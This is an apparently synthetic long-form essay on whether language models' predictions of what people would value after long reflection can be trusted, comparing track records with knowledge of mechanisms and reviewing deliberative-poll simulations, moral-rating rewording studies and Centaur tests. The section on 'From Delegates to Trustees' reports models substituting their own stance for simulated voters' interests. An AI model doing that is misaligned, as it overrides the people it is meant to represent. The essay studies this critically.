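# Judging a Model's Predictions of What People Would Value After Long Reflection: Track Record or Knowledge of How It Works

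## What is being predicted, and where checking stops

People approve of things and later, once they know more, wish they hadn't. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be used to try to predict such changes of mind. Someone describes a person or group and specifies an improvement in what they know or how long they have thought, and the model generates a prediction of what they would then approve of, called an *endorsement prediction*. If the improvement is small, researchers can make it with real people and compare the prediction with what those people then approve of. They can't do this if the improvement is large, so anyone who wants to rely on the prediction needs other grounds. The candidates are the model's past correct predictions about small improvements and knowledge of how it produces its predictions, but it isn't obvious that either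 justifies relying on predictions about large improvements.

### Four versions of one question

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He uses the question to show that people can care a good deal about how their moral ideas get extended to a hard case without having a clear sense of how they would extend them. In an invented example, 120 of 200 adults in one city say yes, and a model has to predict how many would say yes after some improvement.

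Researchers can first test how learning the facts changes people's answers. They give a random half of the group a sheet on what pigs can feel, what the experiments have done for patients and what could replace the experiments, then ask everyone the question again a week later. The answers from the half without the sheet show how far opinion would have drifted anyway. The researchers then know within days whether the model's number was close.

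The same design works for a weekend of discussion, though it costs more and the prediction must specify more details, such as who chairs, which experts attend, and whether a patient or an animal keeper speaks first. If these details are left open, the prediction could refer to many different weekends.

Nobody can check a prediction about ten years of study until the ten years are up, which is too late for any decision due this year. By then some of the two hundred people will have died or lost interest, laboratories may have stopped using pigs, and the model will be long out of service. Researchers could look instead for people who have already studied the matter for a decade, but those people chose to study it, so they may differ from the two hundred, who did not.

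We can't check a prediction of what people would value after unlimited reflection by asking them, now or later, because no one has reflected without limit. No experiment comes close enough to unlimited reflection to settle what would happen.

The fact sheet and the weekend are examples of *mild idealization*, an improvement small enough to carry out on real people. Ten years of study and unlimited reflection are examples of *deep idealization*, an improvement nobody can carry out now. The *checkable range* is the set of cases where someone can compare an endorsement prediction with what real people go on to say. A research team that started the ten-year study today would extend this range in 2036, but only for the one question and group it studied.

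All four predictions are about what the two hundred people would approve of, and those people could be wrong. Carlsmith makes the related point that in ethics we can observe where consensus forms, but no experiment can show whether the consensus is correct. One moral theory treats where consensus would form and what is correct as the same question. According to the reference article *normative extrapolated volition*, asking what is right, so far as the question means anything, is asking what we would get by extrapolating our present way of deciding, in directions such as knowing more or having time for more arguments. Someone can want the prediction, and ask whether it is any good, without accepting that theory.

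### Why anyone wants the deep prediction

Much of the interest goes back to Yudkowsky (2004), who asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should be built to do. In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. He proposes that the machine act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes agree. He includes more than missing facts because people's values can also improve. People once accepted slavery as normal, and our descendants may think as badly of some present practice, with keeping chimpanzees in cages among his candidates. A machine that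 held its makers' current values fixed would therefore preserve their moral mistakes.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls the wider strategy indirect normativity. Because we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest, designers would specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Bostrom also proposed a principle of epistemic deference. As the EA Forum summarizes it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to them whenever feasible. The principle assumes that the machine's beliefs are better than ours, but for predictions that cannot be checked, somebody would first have to establish that.

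Even without a machine that runs the world, AI systems would need to predict what people would value on reflection. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, rejects the aim of building such a machine, but still expects advanced AI systems to face questions that they cannot simply hand back to people. Some will be too complicated to explain, some will leave no time to ask, and some will get a yes or a no from the same person depending on how they are phrased. His main example is manipulation. A system that can foresee how each phrasing will influence its listener needs some view of which kinds of influence the listener would accept on reflection. It cannot get that view by asking, because asking already uses that influence.

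Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to the aim itself. They argue that Yudkowsky's proposal treats humanity's moral disagreements as if they all came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. In their view, some moral disagreement is fundamental. Societies hold together through courts, legislatures and shared norms for handling conflict, and there need not be a hidden common goal for a machine to find. In the pig example, this would mean that no amount of study would bring the two hundred to one answer.

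That may well be true, but it is more an objection to the word "coherent" than to prediction. "After ten years, 110 would accept the experiments and 90 would not, and neither side would change its mind" is a perfectly good endorsement prediction. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave options open. The objection is stronger on two other points. First, a correct forecast of what most people would come to think gives nobody an obvious right to impose it on the rest. Second, Leibo and colleagues deny that there is a single correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. If they are right, "on reflection" is incomplete until someone specifies whose standards the reflection follows.

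### No shortcut through present opinion

Showing today's people the deep prediction and asking whether they recognize themselves in it is an unreliable way around the limit on checking, because they might reject an accurate prediction. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty when he considered a similar check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the machine's extrapolated outcome and return a single yes or no. If Americans of 1800 were shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriage between black and white people, and their disgust would count against an accurate forecast of what their descendants accept.

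His notion of *distance* explains why. An extrapolated wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible. Approval today can therefore confirm a prediction only at short distance. Further out, correct and incorrect predictions may both baffle the person. Distance differs somewhat from depth of idealization, since ten years of study might lead to a conclusion that anyone would accept in five minutes, though nobody could know that beforehand.

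Kazeev and Phan (2026) still make this complaint in *Position*, a paper against training AI on aggregated human preferences. Like Yudkowsky, they favor an idealized target over the preferences people reveal, but they object that his version requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They would put accuracy and competence first, which can be checked against the world now, unlike the output of an extrapolation.

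### Two grounds for trust

A *track record* is the list of a predictor's successes and failures within the checkable range. It is appealing because it tests the whole system at once, including parts that nobody thought to examine. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, if a model has come close in 190 out of 200 cases involving fact sheets and weekends, it is tracking something about people, however it turns out to work.

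But all 190 successes come from cases that could be checked. Suppose that in the checked weekends the group nearly always moved toward the view more common among its university graduates. A model could score very well by predicting that move every time, without using any information about which arguments persuaded people. The view's popularity among graduates would then be a *surface cue*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the checked cases but isn't the reason for it. After ten years of study, all two hundred people know more about pigs than the graduates did at the start, so the cue no longer indicates which view the group will reach. A change between the cases on which a model was trained or tested and the cases on which people then use it is a *distribution shift*. Deep idealization involves two such shifts, because both the questions and the people become unfamiliar.

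This is why people are interested in *mechanism*, the steps by which a system turns its input into its output, described well enough to say what would happen if someone changed a step. A model might work by identifying which considerations each person already gives weight to, and then which facts bear on them. Removing the evidence about pain from the fact sheet should then change its predictions for people who object to suffering, but not for those who object to the cost. Someone who knew that the model worked this way could say something about how it will behave on cases that no one has checked. The evidence for a mechanism might come from the model's own stated reasoning, if that reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reports the considerations that in fact produced the answer. It might also come from *interpretability*, the study of a network's internal computations, with interventions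 that test what each part does. Carlsmith calls judging a result by what produced it process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the result itself.

The dispute is about whether knowledge of a model's mechanism can justify confidence in its predictions beyond the checkable range, and whether success within that range might rest on surface cues that fail outside it. Both could be true of different models. Yudkowsky wrote that he would trust a design "only to the extent I see that it works", which seems to favor judging by results, but he also wanted extrapolations that proceed by firm steps. Even those who put knowledge of the mechanism first also need the *transfer assumption*, which is that what decides people's endorsement in mild idealization still decides it in deep idealization. Inspecting a neural network cannot establish this, because it is an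 assumption about human beings.

### How a deep prediction goes wrong

A model can misjudge people. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write biographies for a hundred fictional American voters. They then asked four models to predict how each voter would vote on a policy and, as a separate task, to estimate how much a yes or a no would benefit that voter over time. The researchers converted these estimates into votes. On raising immigration, GPT-4o's predicted votes showed 66% support, while the votes based on its long-term estimates showed 98%. For Claude Haiku the figures were 46% and 92%. On contested policies generally, the long-term estimates shifted toward the position the model took when it was given no voter to consider.

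Near unanimity on immigration among a hundred deliberately varied simulated Americans is hard to believe, and a model that substitutes its own opinion for the person's would produce that result. The drift does not prove the judgments false, and the evidence is limited because the voters were simulated, the models are now old, and long-term benefit differs from what someone would endorse on reflection. On questions where experts largely agree, such as fluoride in drinking water, the same drift mostly moved the votes toward the expert view because the models' default stance already matched it, so an evaluator who scored only those questions would have recorded an improvement.

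A model can know people as they are now and still lack the means to predict what they would value after long reflection, even when that prediction has a right answer. In the seventh year of study, for example, somebody might find an argument about pigs that no one had thought of, or a way of measuring pain that changes the question. More data on the two hundred adults of today would not have helped the model predict this. Yudkowsky reports that when he worked on what he ought to care about, he found solutions he could not have predicted, and could not even have said in advance what kind of solutions they would be.

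In other cases there may be no right answer, because the specification doesn't fix even the odds. "Unlimited reflection" does not say in what order the arguments arrive, and if the order matters, different orders lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the pigs, and he thinks that even one value system might yield different verdicts depending on how one refines its concepts. Wishes can also contradict themselves, which Yudkowsky calls *muddle*. For example, a man might not want a banana when given one, but complain when it is withheld. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable or random. A model can still be right about a random wish, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but Yudkowsky concedes that with enough spread it would no longer be possible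 to speak of what humanity "wanted" at all. When there is no right answer, a model that answers "124 of the two hundred" is mistaken, as it would be with any other number.

Yudkowsky proposes that when the extrapolation grows too chaotic, the machine should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing. A language model could similarly answer that the group has no settled view to predict. Researchers can test whether a model gives that answer at the right times by running the same weekend with ten separate groups and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. This test, too, works only for a reflection short enough to run ten times.

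## Reading the track record

A track record for endorsement predictions exists only where researchers have made one by giving real people the fact sheet or the weekend of discussion and then asking them again. A weather service can build its record with little effort because the weather it predicts happens anyway.

### How to build one

The researchers first fix the idealization, down to the exact text of the fact sheet and the date of the second survey, and decide how close a prediction must come to count as correct. In the example of the two hundred adults and the pigs, that might mean within ten people of the real number. They hand out the fact sheet only after the model has made its prediction and they have stored it, with a date, somewhere they can't edit it.

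The order of these steps matters because a team that sees the prediction before writing the fact sheet can unintentionally write one that makes the prediction come true. A language model's answer also varies with the phrasing of the question, and often from one run to the next, so a team that picks its prediction after the results are in can usually find a run that fits. The model may also have learned the result from its training text, as it could with a poll from 2019, so the reflection should take place after the training data end.

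A score means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as a simple rule that anyone could apply without knowing much about people. The obvious baseline is to predict that nobody changes their mind. If 120 of the 200 people accept the experiments before reading the sheet and 126 accept them afterwards, this rule predicts 120, which counts as correct because it is within ten of the result. A model that predicts 124 is also counted as correct.

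The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, is a fairly standard format for a weekend of discussion. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls covering 65 policy proposals to test whether chatting with a language model shifts people's views in the way deliberation does. Across 4,088 participants, the two sets of shifts were positively correlated. About a quarter of the participants served as a comparison group, like the half of the two hundred who get no fact sheet. They chatted about travel instead, and the changes in their views had no detectable relation to the polls. The study measured influence, though,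 and a model can push people in the direction deliberation would have taken them without being able to predict how far they would go.

### The nearest thing to a real test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded a language model's forecasts of a deliberative poll in advance and then scored them. The closest, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), replayed a 2017 poll in which a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six.

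Among real panelists who chose a side, 57.0% favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% at the end. Support for resuming in the six simulated panels started between 29% and 89% and finished between 31% and 49%, so all six ended up favoring a halt, while the real panel recommended resuming. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have missed the real panel's final figure by 2.2 points, whereas the models missed it by 10 to 29 points.

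That lopsided result leaves out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Jang and colleagues also compared the full three-way split, using total variation distance, which is the share of people who would have to switch answers to turn one split into the other. After the debates, the models were 0.13 to 0.29 away from the real panel. Based on the panel's own figures, a prediction that nobody changes their mind would be about 0.32 away, worse than any of the six models. A slightly less simple prediction, that the undecided will divide as everyone else already has, would be about 0.04 away, better than all six. A team that chose its baseline and its score after seeing these numbers could report either a success or a failure.

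Totals can also hide most of the changes in individuals' positions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three large deliberative polls, found that participants reorder their positions relative to one another instead of simply shifting together. If thirty people move in each direction, the total stays the same, and a model that predicted no movement gets a perfect score. A good record therefore includes scores for predictions about individuals as well as groups. That wasn't possible for Shin-Kori, because the organizers released individual answers only from the first survey.

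None of this shows whether a language model could predict a deliberative poll, because the simulations weren't forecasts. The models role-played citizens using five facts about each, while the real session ran for three days with experts and moderators. When the researchers asked directly which side the panel had recommended, all six models answered correctly, but they were recalling a known result. A fair test would be to have a model forecast the outcome of a panel that hasn't met yet.

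### What 180 out of 200 supports

Suppose someone runs that test properly, and over a few years a model makes 200 predictions about fact sheets and weekends, of which 180 turn out correct. Its error rate is 10%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 7% to 15%. Roughly speaking, if the true error rate were outside that range, 20 misses in 200 would be surprising. How impressive the model's record is depends on the baseline. If always predicting that nobody changes their mind gets 170 of the same cases right, the model has cut the misses from 30 to 20, which is useful but not remarkable.

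The interval assumes that the cases were drawn at random from a larger pool, and it applies only to that pool. Someone who draws 200 marbles from an urn and finds 20 red ones can estimate the share of red marbles in that urn, but not in the one next to it. The pool here contained no predictions about what people would value after ten years of study, because no researcher could have checked them. The interval therefore doesn't apply to such predictions, even if it is widened.

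The same problem can arise within the checkable range. Suppose 160 of the cases were fact sheets, with 8 misses, and 40 were weekends, with 12. The total is still 20 misses in 200, but the error rate for weekend predictions is 30%, with an interval of about 18% to 45%. The pooled rate of 10% is right only for someone whose future cases come in the same mixture.

The cases may also be less independent than they look. If the 200 predictions came from ten weekends with twenty questions each, one forceful speaker could cause a dozen misses at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between misses from the same weekend, the 200 cases carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 4% to 23%. The record also covers only one model, which its developer will probably have replaced by the time anyone has collected results and fact sheets from 200 weekends.

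Someone who trusts results can reasonably reply that we should look at how the error rate changes with depth of reflection instead of pooling it. In the example above, the rise from 5% for a fact sheet to 30% for a weekend is a clear warning about anything longer. If the rate had stayed at 10% from fact sheets through weekends to month-long courses, that would be a decent reason to trust the model on a three-month course. It would be a much weaker reason to trust it on unlimited reflection, because the error rate could still rise sharply beyond the depths anyone has measured. Whether to expect such a rise depends on why the model has been right so far.

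### Two predictors with the same record

Two toy programs show how the reason can matter. Before seeing the fact sheet, 120 of the 200 people accept the experiments and 80 object. Of those 80, 50 object because of the animals' pain and 30 because they think the experiments don't help patients. The fact sheet contains good evidence that the experiments do help patients.

One program uses a list of each person's reasons. It identifies the 30 people whose reasons the evidence removes and applies a rate from earlier cases, in which two-thirds of such people change their answer. That adds 20 people, so it predicts that 140 will accept the experiments. The other program uses the surface cue from the earlier example, the view of the group's university graduates. Among the graduates, 80% accept the experiments, compared with 60% of the whole group. The program's rule is that the group will close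 half the gap, so it predicts 70%, which is also 140 people.

The programs may agree because graduates have already come across most of the facts that researchers put on fact sheets, so graduates' views match the ones other people will hold after reading the sheet. As long as that holds, the programs can give the same number in all 200 checked cases, and so be right in the same 180 and wrong in the same 20.

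Suppose the group studies for ten years, and in that time everyone learns that laboratory-grown tissue works as well as a pig. Most of those who accepted the experiments did so because patients needed them, and that reason no longer holds. The program that follows reasons predicts that perhaps 40 people will still accept them. The program that follows the cue can't predict a number near 40, because its rule only moves the group toward the graduates' original view. Even if someone applies the rule again for each year of study, the prediction rises toward 160 and no further. At most one of these predictions is right, and both may be wrong, since over ten years people may find reasons that nobody had listed.

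Both programs would have produced the record of 180 out of 200, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. Collecting 2,000 cases of the same kind would narrow the interval for the error rate to about 9% to 11%, but it still wouldn't change those odds. A checkable case on which the programs disagree would, such as a fact sheet that includes something the graduates hadn't heard.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) documents this problem in real networks. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data that the model hasn't seen). Models with matching held-out scores performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some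 of these models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. An engineer could not have chosen between the models using their held-out scores alone.

Those models are now old and were far more specialized than a chatbot, but the Shin-Kori study has a recent example. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, Jang and colleagues checked whether the simulated citizens put the groups in the right order. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna, both got all 21 comparisons right. The researchers then reran the simulation with an invented name for the plant. GPT-6-sol's initial support for resuming construction went from 47% to 43%, while GPT-6-luna's went from about 70% to 43%. The arguments for and against finishing a reactor hardly depend on its name, yet GPT-6-luna's initial support did, and no one could have told that from its perfect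 score on the 21 comparisons.

### What people want now

Two existing records compare language models with real people, though neither involves reflection. The more recent one concerns present preferences. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories cover topics such as income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

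This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds. Suppose 70% of people prefer one life to the other. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always picks the more popular life will agree with 70% of people. It can therefore beat the baseline without any information about the individual. Still, picking the more popular life takes some information about what people want, and Abdel Haq and colleagues also found that the model gave several features of a life about as much weight as people did. A model that failed here probably couldn't predict what people would want on reflection. But the participants gave only their current preferences, so the study can't show whether the model's predictions would still have matched their answers if new facts or a month's thought had changed their minds.

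### How opinion moves over the years

The other record does involve change. In the working paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) set out to test whether language models can forecast shifts in American values, using data from the General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972. In an accompanying book chapter, *Simulating Values*, he describes giving GPT-4o the results for 17 survey questions up to 2021 and asking it for the 2024 figures. He reports that the model beat statistical baselines by a factor of 2.2.

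That factor comes from comparing GPT-4o with the weakest baseline in his table, the historical mean, which predicts that a figure will return to its long-run average. That is a very poor guess for opinions that have climbed for decades. GPT-4o was off by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the historical mean by 10.6. A straight line through the past results was off by 7.2, or 1.5 times GPT-4o's error. In a longer test, from 2010 to 2024, an older model was off by 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming that nothing would change. However, that model's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have learned from most of the period it was forecasting.

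GPT-4o's worst miss was on a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Ghenis tracks the share of people who answer "not wrong at all". In the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, 159 of 1,448 people gave that answer in 1973, or 11%, which matches his series. The share had reached 62% by 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the survey found 55%.

The drop from 2022 was closer to six or seven points than the 17 that *Simulating Values* reports. The paper gives 72% for 2022, but Ghenis's own tabulation of the survey data has 61%, compared with 55% in 2024. Changes in how people took the survey might explain some of the drop, though the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, interviewers met people face to face until 2018, the pandemic forced a switch to the web in 2021, and since 2022 the survey has mixed web, face-to-face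 and telephone answers. NORC warns that differences between results since 2021 and older trends may partly reflect these changes in method.

Polling by a different company, Gallup, shows the same reversal, so it is probably real. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who call same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and then held at about that level. Fortune (2026) gives the latest figure as 62%. Yearly results from Gallup (2025) date the drop to May 2023, some months before GPT-4o's training data ended. The model may therefore have missed a reversal that had already been reported, perhaps because it was prompted to answer as a social scientist in 2021.

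One bad miss among 17 questions doesn't discredit GPT-4o's record, but this one matters because it came when a trend reversed. A program that simply continues trends will do well while they last and fail when one reverses, and the straight-line forecast failed here too. GPT-4o did better than the straight line overall, so it was probably doing more than extending trends, but whatever else it was doing didn't help on this question.

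Ghenis still forecasts the year 2100, predicting 80% acceptance with an 80% interval of 69% to 91%. He suggests that long-term projections may be more reliable than short-term ones, because younger generations replace older ones whatever happens in a single year. He has a point, since a slow trend can continue despite a bad year. But his interval for 2100 is narrower than his interval for 2030, and he set the width of his intervals using forecasts only three years long, which can't show how far opinion might move in 76 years.

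Even a perfect record of this kind would cover only predictions of social change, which is a stand-in for reflection. The survey mostly questions new people each time, so part of the change comes from older people dying and younger ones growing up, not from anyone reconsidering their views. The rest comes from a mix of reconsideration, campaigns, fashion and party loyalty. Opinion in 2024 may have moved toward or away from what people would endorse after thinking it over, and a forecast of the survey could be correct in either case. Ghenis acknowledges that his design assumes extrapolation over time is valid.

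Experiments are a better stand-in, because researchers show people something and measure its effect on them. Ghenis cites a study in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in social-science experiments had a correlation of .85 with the real effects. But a correlation doesn't measure how far off the predictions are, and this also applies to the .95 that researchers have reported for a model's moral ratings. Suppose three fact sheets really change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 6, 12 and 18. The correlation is 1, but each of the model's errors is twice as large as if it had predicted no change at all.

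## Testing whether success rests on surface cues

A model that bases its predictions on people's reasons and one that bases them on the views of the group's graduates can have identical records if they are never tested on a case where their predictions differ. Researchers can create such a case by taking one that the model already gets right and editing it so that the surface cue and the real reason lead to different answers.

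### How to edit a case

One kind of edit changes the meaning but keeps nearly all the words. Suppose the fact sheet on pigs says that most patients recovered sooner because of the experiments. The researchers write a second sheet with "few" in place of "most" and ask people outside the study whether it makes sense. They give each sheet to a random half of the two hundred people and ask the model to predict both results. Suppose 70% of those who read "most" accept the experiments, and 40% of those who read "few" do. A model that predicts 69% and 42% has used the content of the sheet. If it predicts 69% and 68% instead, its accurate prediction for the original sheet came from luck or a surface cue.

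The opposite edit keeps the meaning and changes the words, such as by retelling a case in the first person or adding a trivial detail. An editor can easily change the meaning by accident, so people have to check the edited cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers checked 100 edited moral dilemmas and judged that all of them kept the central conflict, and 94 passed every check. Researchers need both kinds of edit, because a model that never changes its prediction will do perfectly when only the wording changes and badly when the meaning does.

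In a different procedure, the researchers delete the facts needed for the task from the sheet but leave the title and the survey question. They then compare the model's new prediction with the answers of people who read the full sheet. If the prediction is as close as before, the model didn't need to read the facts. It might have guessed them from the title, though, so a stricter version replaces them with false information.

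How far accuracy should fall when the facts are removed depends on how much the facts matter. If a prediction that nobody changes their mind is off by 20 people, and the model is off by 4 with the full sheet, the model's error should grow toward 20 without the facts. If the no-change prediction is off by only 5, the model has little accuracy to lose and the test can't show much.

### One changed letter

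Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 short moral scenarios from older psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings, which encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human participants.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 did well because the scenarios resembled its training text. They reworded 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. In one, changing a single letter turned cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" into cutting it off "to shave him". Of 400 Americans recruited online, 374 passed an attention check. Each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely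 ethical).

GPT-3.5, OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur received the same instructions, along with some example ratings. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B on about ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments.

When the scenario was changed so that the elder was getting a shave, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the two were 3.86 and 3.81.

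| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Average shift in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |
| Repeating people's original ratings | 1.00 | .54 | 0 |

The bottom row is a baseline that gives each reworded sentence the score people gave the original. Its scores correlate at .54 with people's ratings of the reworded versions. Neither OpenAI model had a higher correlation, and those for Llama and Centaur were only slightly higher.

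The high correlations for the originals are also less impressive than they look. All 30 originals describe something plainly good or bad, and people's averages form two tight clusters near +3 and −3. A rater who answered only "good" or "bad" would correlate at .99 with those averages, as high as any of the four models. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) mentions a similar result from another study, in which a model's averages correlated almost perfectly with people's even though its ratings differed from theirs on most scenarios.

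The experiment has weaknesses. About ten of the reworded sentences describe things that hardly anyone does, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A reader could reasonably take these for typos, although the instructions warned that strange wording was not a mistake. Answers to the reworded versions also varied widely, so an average near zero can hide strong disagreement. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection still averaged 1.76, which suggests that some participants missed the changed word too.

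Odd sentences can't explain all of the errors, because some of GPT-4o-mini's worst were on ordinary sentences. It gave −3.80 to taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win, and −3.90 to running on the course in order to win. People gave running on the course 1.22.

The result is less clear for Llama and Centaur. Schröder and colleagues correlated each rater's scores for the reworded versions with that rater's scores for the originals. The correlation was .54 for people, .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur, and the differences from people were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, the drop in agreement with people was significant for all four models, and in a further test, a single regression line could not adequately describe both people and either Llama or Centaur. So Llama and Centaur responded to the rewording, but differently from people.

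The models were also small or are now old, and they were asked to rate the actions, not to forecast how Americans would rate them. A model might do better at forecasting. Even so, the experiment shows that a correlation of .95 can be very weak evidence of accurate endorsement predictions, which depend on how people respond when the facts change.

### A predictor without its instructions

Centaur was also the subject of the best-known recent test that removes information. In one of the experiments it learned from, people plant trees in two gardens. They see how leafy and how branchy each tree is, press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and gradually learn which trees grow best in each garden. Centaur receives the instructions, followed by a record of what one participant saw, pressed and scored. It then gives a probability for each key the participant might press next, and its score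 depends on the probability it gave the key they pressed.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. In the third they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. They compared Centaur's performance with that of cognitive models, formulas that psychologists had designed for each task.

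Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced by the false order, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again, and a program can use that habit to predict the next press without any information about trees.

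Still, Centaur did significantly better with the true text than with any of the altered versions, on every task, so it was making some use of what they lacked. The version with the false order also kept the record of trials, which includes lines showing the participant how many points a tree would have earned. A reader could work out most of the task from those lines.

The test with the false instruction is doubtful because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do. If the instructions are to press J every time and the record shows somebody pressing both keys, that person isn't following the instructions, and J every time would be a bad prediction. The version with only the key presses avoids this problem. But a predictor given only the key presses ought to use them, and its success against the cognitive models may be evidence of their weaknesses as much as of Centaur's.

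Defenders can also point to Centaur's success on tasks that were not in its training data, which Liu and Ding acknowledge. Memorized answers can't explain that success, but a habit such as repeating one's last choice could, since people probably have it in new tasks too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did on the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. These models had no special training on the task and were given only a description of its structure.

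So part of Centaur's success doesn't depend on its instructions, but nobody has shown how large that part is. An endorsement predictor should go through the same test. If it predicts the outcome of a weekend of discussion about as well without being given the topic, its accuracy mostly reflects how such weekends usually turn out.

### Attitudes that share no words

Models' success doesn't rest entirely on surface cues. Americans who want the government to prioritize climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society, though statements of these two views share almost no words. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, could predict links like this. They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements. Then they gave GPT-4o one statement and a possible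 answer, asked how a person who gave that answer would respond to another statement, and repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer.

The links implied by GPT-4o's predictions correlated at .77 with the real ones. Ma and Powell then kept only pairs whose texts a separate program scored as dissimilar, so that similar wording couldn't help, and the correlation was still .72. If GPT-4o had been relying mainly on shared vocabulary, the correlation should have fallen much further.

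GPT-4o also predicted individuals' answers to a survey statement from their answers to eight dissimilar ones, picking the exact answer out of five options 41.9% of the time. Chance was 29.4%, and a statistical model trained on the survey itself reached 45.5%, so GPT-4o's improvement over chance was more than three-quarters of the trained model's. Similar wording still biased GPT-4o, which tended to overestimate links between people's answers when the wording suggested a stronger link than existed, and to underestimate them when it suggested a weaker one.

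This is good evidence that GPT-4o had learned something about how Americans' opinions fit together, but what it learned may have been party politics. A program that guesses someone's party from their view on guns, then gives that party's view on climate, would do well on many of these pairs. Party is a deeper cue than shared words, but it can still mislead when the task is to predict a change of mind. Ma and Powell measured which opinions go together across different people at one time, but someone who reads a fact sheet and changes their mind about guns may keep the same view of climate change.

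### How newer models do

Several studies from 2026 ran related tests on newer models, with mixed results. The closest to Schröder and colleagues' experiment is *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), which made small changes to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. The changes were ones known to affect people, such as spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a family member. Nearly all of the 22 models responded to these small changes in meaning and became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

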